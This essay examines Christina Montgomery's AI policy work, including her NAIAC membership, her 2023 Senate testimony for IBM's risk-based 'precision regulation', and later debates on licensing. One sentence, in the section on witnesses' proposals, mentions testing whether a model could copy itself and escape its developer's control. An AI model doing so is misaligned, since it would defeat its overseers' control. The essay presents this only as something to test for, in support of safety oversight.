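In April 2022 the Commerce Department appointed Montgomery to the new National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of outside experts that advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, provides the committee's staff. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists Montgomery among the first 27 members. Twelve of them worked for technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, and most of the others came from universities and nonprofits.

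Members were unpaid and served three-year terms. They had to disclose their finances and certify that they were not registered lobbyists. According to the committee's first report (NAIAC, 2023), they also had to withdraw from any matter in which their employer had a financial interest, unless an exception or waiver applied.

### How the committee produced advice

The committee began with five working groups, and each member joined two. Montgomery joined those on trustworthy AI and the workforce. Each group gathered information and wrote a draft, which the full committee debated and revised until it reached consensus. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) bars subgroups from sending advice directly to the president. Her own contribution is hard to isolate because the recommendations carry the committee's name.

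The first report, in May 2023, proposed 24 actions. On trustworthy AI, it recommended wider use of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, starting with a trial in at least three federal agencies. It also called for senior AI officials across government and more resources for enforcing civil rights law in cases involving AI. On the workforce, it recommended better labour market data, AI training for civil servants and easier immigration for technical specialists. The report combined the work of five groups under four themes, so people outside Montgomery's two groups probably drafted some of these recommendations.

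Five months later, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered much of the same ground. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) matches the committee's proposals to parts of the order, which included a chief AI officer in each agency and a White House council to coordinate policy. The committee may well have had some influence, but it was assessing its own work, and some of its proposals endorsed existing plans, such as a national AI research resource that a separate task force had designed. The committee's more ambitious idea of a degree-granting academy for digital civil servants had no equivalent in the order, which instead required officials to plan how to recruit and develop AI staff. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

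Some members wanted the first report to go further. In Data & Society's *Member Perspective*, they welcomed many of the report's recommendations but said they had pressed the committee to start from core values that would outlast changes in the technology.

Montgomery was still a member of the committee in May 2024. Her term would have ended around April 2025, a month before she joined General Motors, but it is unclear exactly when she left. On 28 January 2025, the committee voted to back a draft report on ten priorities for the new Trump administration, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). Montgomery may have taken part in that vote.

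The committee still exists but looks dormant. In July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* listed no upcoming meetings and offered members' names only on request, though it still invited nominations. The committee's charter runs until September 2028. The Trump administration has set up its own AI task force. The task force planned a study of AI's risks and formed several committees at its first meeting in October 2026, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

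While at IBM, Montgomery also served on the AI Commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. She sat on the advisory board of the Future of Privacy Forum and the advisory council of the Center for Information Policy Leadership, two think tanks that work on data policy with companies' support. She joined the IAPP's board in January 2024. There is little public evidence of what she told these groups.

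### Precision regulation

Montgomery's best-known public appearance was at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 16 May 2023. The other witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry. Several senators thought Congress had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever having come before to "plead with us to regulate them".

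Montgomery spoke for IBM, which wanted rules for particular uses of AI, based on their risk, rather than for the technology itself. IBM called this precision regulation. In her written testimony, she compared AI to a wrench. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or an airplane, but the safety rules for those products depend on what they are for, not on the wrench.

Her proposal had four parts:

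- **Rules matched to risk.** A system that helps decide who gets a loan, a home or a job would face stricter rules than a chatbot that recommends restaurants.
- **Defined high-risk uses.** The government would say in advance which uses were high-risk, based partly on how severe the harm could be and how likely it was.
- **Disclosure.** People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system and whether they could speak to a person instead. Developers would also have to disclose how they had built a model, how it performed and what data they had trained it on.
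- **Impact assessments.** Companies would have to test high-risk systems for bias and other effects on the public, and attest that they had done so.

Under these rules, a bank that bought a model to screen loan applicants would have to assess it for bias before using it. Montgomery also wanted whoever deployed a high-risk system to keep monitoring and retesting it. Much of the work would therefore fall on the bank rather than the model's developer. The duty to disclose training data is an exception. It applies to the developer however the model is used, so to that extent her proposal did regulate the technology.

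She also thought that any company developing or using AI should have, or be required to have, strong internal governance, including a senior official in charge of AI ethics and an ethics board or similar body. IBM already had both, so such a rule would have required little change there.

Montgomery opposed a March 2023 open letter's call for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. She wrote that a pause was unnecessary because "these systems are within our control today". When Senator Josh Hawley suggested that a pause would give people time to develop safety standards, she doubted that one was practical but agreed that safety protocols should be a priority.

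Altman also opposed the pause, preferring audits and safety tests. Marcus had signed the letter, but told Hawley that his main concern was the release of systems to 100 million people without outside review. Montgomery was probably right that a pause would be hard to enforce, but her claim about control was much less well supported. Marcus testified that even the makers of these systems did not fully understand how they worked, and she offered no evidence that they did.

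### Licences and a new agency

The sharpest disagreement was over licensing. A developer would need government permission to build or release certain AI systems, and the government could withdraw that permission. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence. He asked Altman whether AI tools should be licensed too, and whether an agency should oversee them. Altman said yes to both, and Marcus agreed about the agency.

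Montgomery told Graham that she "would have some nuances" and wanted to build on what was already in place. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, she acknowledged that no agency regulated the technology itself, but when Graham asked, "So, should we have one?", she answered, "I don't think so." He then asked whether a developer should need a licence "to produce one of these tools", and she replied, "I think it comes back to--some of them, potentially, yes." Graham cut her off before she could say which, and said he could not understand how she could do without an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever".

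So Montgomery opposed a new agency but did not rule out licences. The two answers are compatible if existing regulators issue the licences, as when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medical device that contains AI. But requiring a licence to produce a general-purpose model would regulate the technology itself, which IBM was asking Congress not to do. She never explained which tools she had in mind.

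Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Montgomery began with transparency and explainability. When Kennedy asked which rules she meant, she cited the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, and said that Congress needed to define the highest-risk uses. She did not name any such uses, although her written testimony had mentioned credit applications and police investigations.

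The other two made more concrete proposals, and a senator could have started drafting a bill from either list. Marcus wanted a safety review before systems were widely released, like the FDA's review of new drugs. He also wanted an agency that could recall dangerous systems, and money for safety research. Altman wanted an agency to license the most capable models, independent audits, and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

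Later in the hearing, Montgomery seemed to change her mind about an agency. Senator Cory Booker noted that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI as well. "Oh, absolutely. Yes," she said. When he asked whether Congress should try to design one, she said that it should make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI and understand new risks, and then said yes again.

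Read literally, this contradicts what she had told Graham. She may have meant only that the government needed more expertise, which would fit her other answers. She had already agreed with Senator Chris Coons that existing regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed. Either way, quoting only the exchange with Graham makes her opposition sound firmer than it was that day.

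### Every agency an AI agency

A week later, in an opinion article for The Hill titled *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, Montgomery urged Congress to make "every agency an AI agency". She argued that the Federal Railroad Administration understands railways and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration understands cars. A new AI regulator, she wrote, would know neither industry, would take years to set up and would overlap with the agencies that did.

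She wanted Congress to give existing agencies money for AI expertise, and to create an AI Center of Competence that would advise them but have no regulatory powers. She also asked for a national law, either on privacy or on AI alone, to ensure that when AI influenced important decisions about people, they would know how the model worked and how it performed in tests for bias.

This is a good argument about self-driving cars but a weaker reply to Altman and Marcus. The agency they wanted would mainly have examined powerful general-purpose models, and knowledge of railways is little help with that. Montgomery also warned that a new regulator would suffer from tight budgets, but so would the dozens of agencies that would hire AI experts under her plan. Her advisory centre was a sensible answer to the shortage of expertise, but it would have had no power to stop a model's release.

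Her position partly matched NAIAC's first report, which also proposed AI leadership in each agency and did not list a new regulator among its 24 actions. NAIAC's chair and vice chair wrote that AI governance must start with a system's risks and benefits "in a particular use case". It is unclear whether Montgomery influenced that wording, since many people in AI policy held the same view.

Senators also sent written questions after the hearing. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, dated 5 June, Montgomery (2023) repeated the main points of precision regulation and added a way to identify harms that existing regulators could not address. She also said IBM wanted two things she had not requested at the hearing: a federal law that would override state laws on similar concerns, and enforcement through agencies "rather than through a private right of action", meaning lawsuits by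 the people harmed.

The second request is hard to reconcile with her testimony. Hawley had proposed letting anyone harmed by generative AI sue in federal court. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told Montgomery that the duty of care IBM favoured seemed to fit that idea, and she replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." Three weeks later, IBM opposed enforcement through private lawsuits.

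The written answer is the better guide to IBM's position because she had time to consider it. She thought courts could settle most questions of liability under the common law, without a new framework for AI, and she was not asking Congress to remove existing rights to sue. But under her plan, someone harmed by a breach of the new rules would have depended on an agency to act, and she had agreed that the agencies were short of resources.

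### Dangers in the model itself

Senator Mazie Hirono raised the main difficulty with regulating AI by its uses. She said the same AI tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and asked how a rule about uses could distinguish between them. Hirono's time ran out before Montgomery could reply.

Precision regulation works best when a known organisation uses AI for a known purpose. A bank can assess a lending model, and a regulator can check the assessment. The approach works less well for fraudsters, who will not file impact assessments, and for general-purpose models, whose developers cannot list every use. Some dangers may also arise before anyone has chosen a use. For example, Altman suggested licensing models that could help create new biological agents. The best time to find out whether a model has that ability is before its release, and its developer is best placed to test for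 it.

Montgomery reasonably argued that rules based on risk would still apply as the technology changed, whereas rules for the technology alone could hinder harmless uses. For example, a ban on biased hiring systems applies whatever software they use, but a licensing threshold needs constant revision. Altman himself said that a threshold based on computing power would have to change as algorithms became more efficient.

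Lawmakers can regulate both the uses of AI and the developers of models. At the hearing, Montgomery described the EU's AI Act as "very consistent" with precision regulation, and its original design was largely about uses. The version that the EU adopted in 2024 kept those rules but added the kind she had warned against, placing duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. That combination seems a better answer to Hirono's question than rules about uses alone.

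### IBM's interests

Montgomery's proposals suited IBM, though she wrote in The Hill that her case against a new regulator did not rest on "ideology or corporate self-interest". A week before the hearing, the company had announced watsonx, a set of AI products for businesses. Rules on how AI is used would have put much of the burden on IBM's customers, who might then have bought its tools for managing AI. A single federal law would have saved it money, as with privacy, and a ban on private enforcement suits would have reduced the risk of large damages.

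Self-interest does not make her arguments wrong. IBM had called for precision regulation for years before ChatGPT made the subject urgent, and some of her proposals, such as disclosing training data, would have put obligations on IBM too. Licensing could also have served OpenAI's interests. Marcus warned the senators that heavy rules might keep out small competitors because only big companies could afford to comply, and Altman agreed. The two requests in Montgomery's written answers are the strongest evidence of self-interest, because they protected companies and she gave no reasons for them.

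### Licensing since the hearing

Altman later backed away from licensing, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval to release powerful models would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Montgomery's earlier answer to Graham, "some of them, potentially, yes," was more favorable to licensing than Altman's new position.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no general federal licence for building or releasing AI models in the United States. The Trump administration has chosen voluntary agreements instead. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said they preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published in October found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought the administration and Congress were not taking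 AI's risks seriously enough, according to Rozen (2026) in *Exclusive-Trump AI task force leaders to meet on Thursday, vice chair says*.
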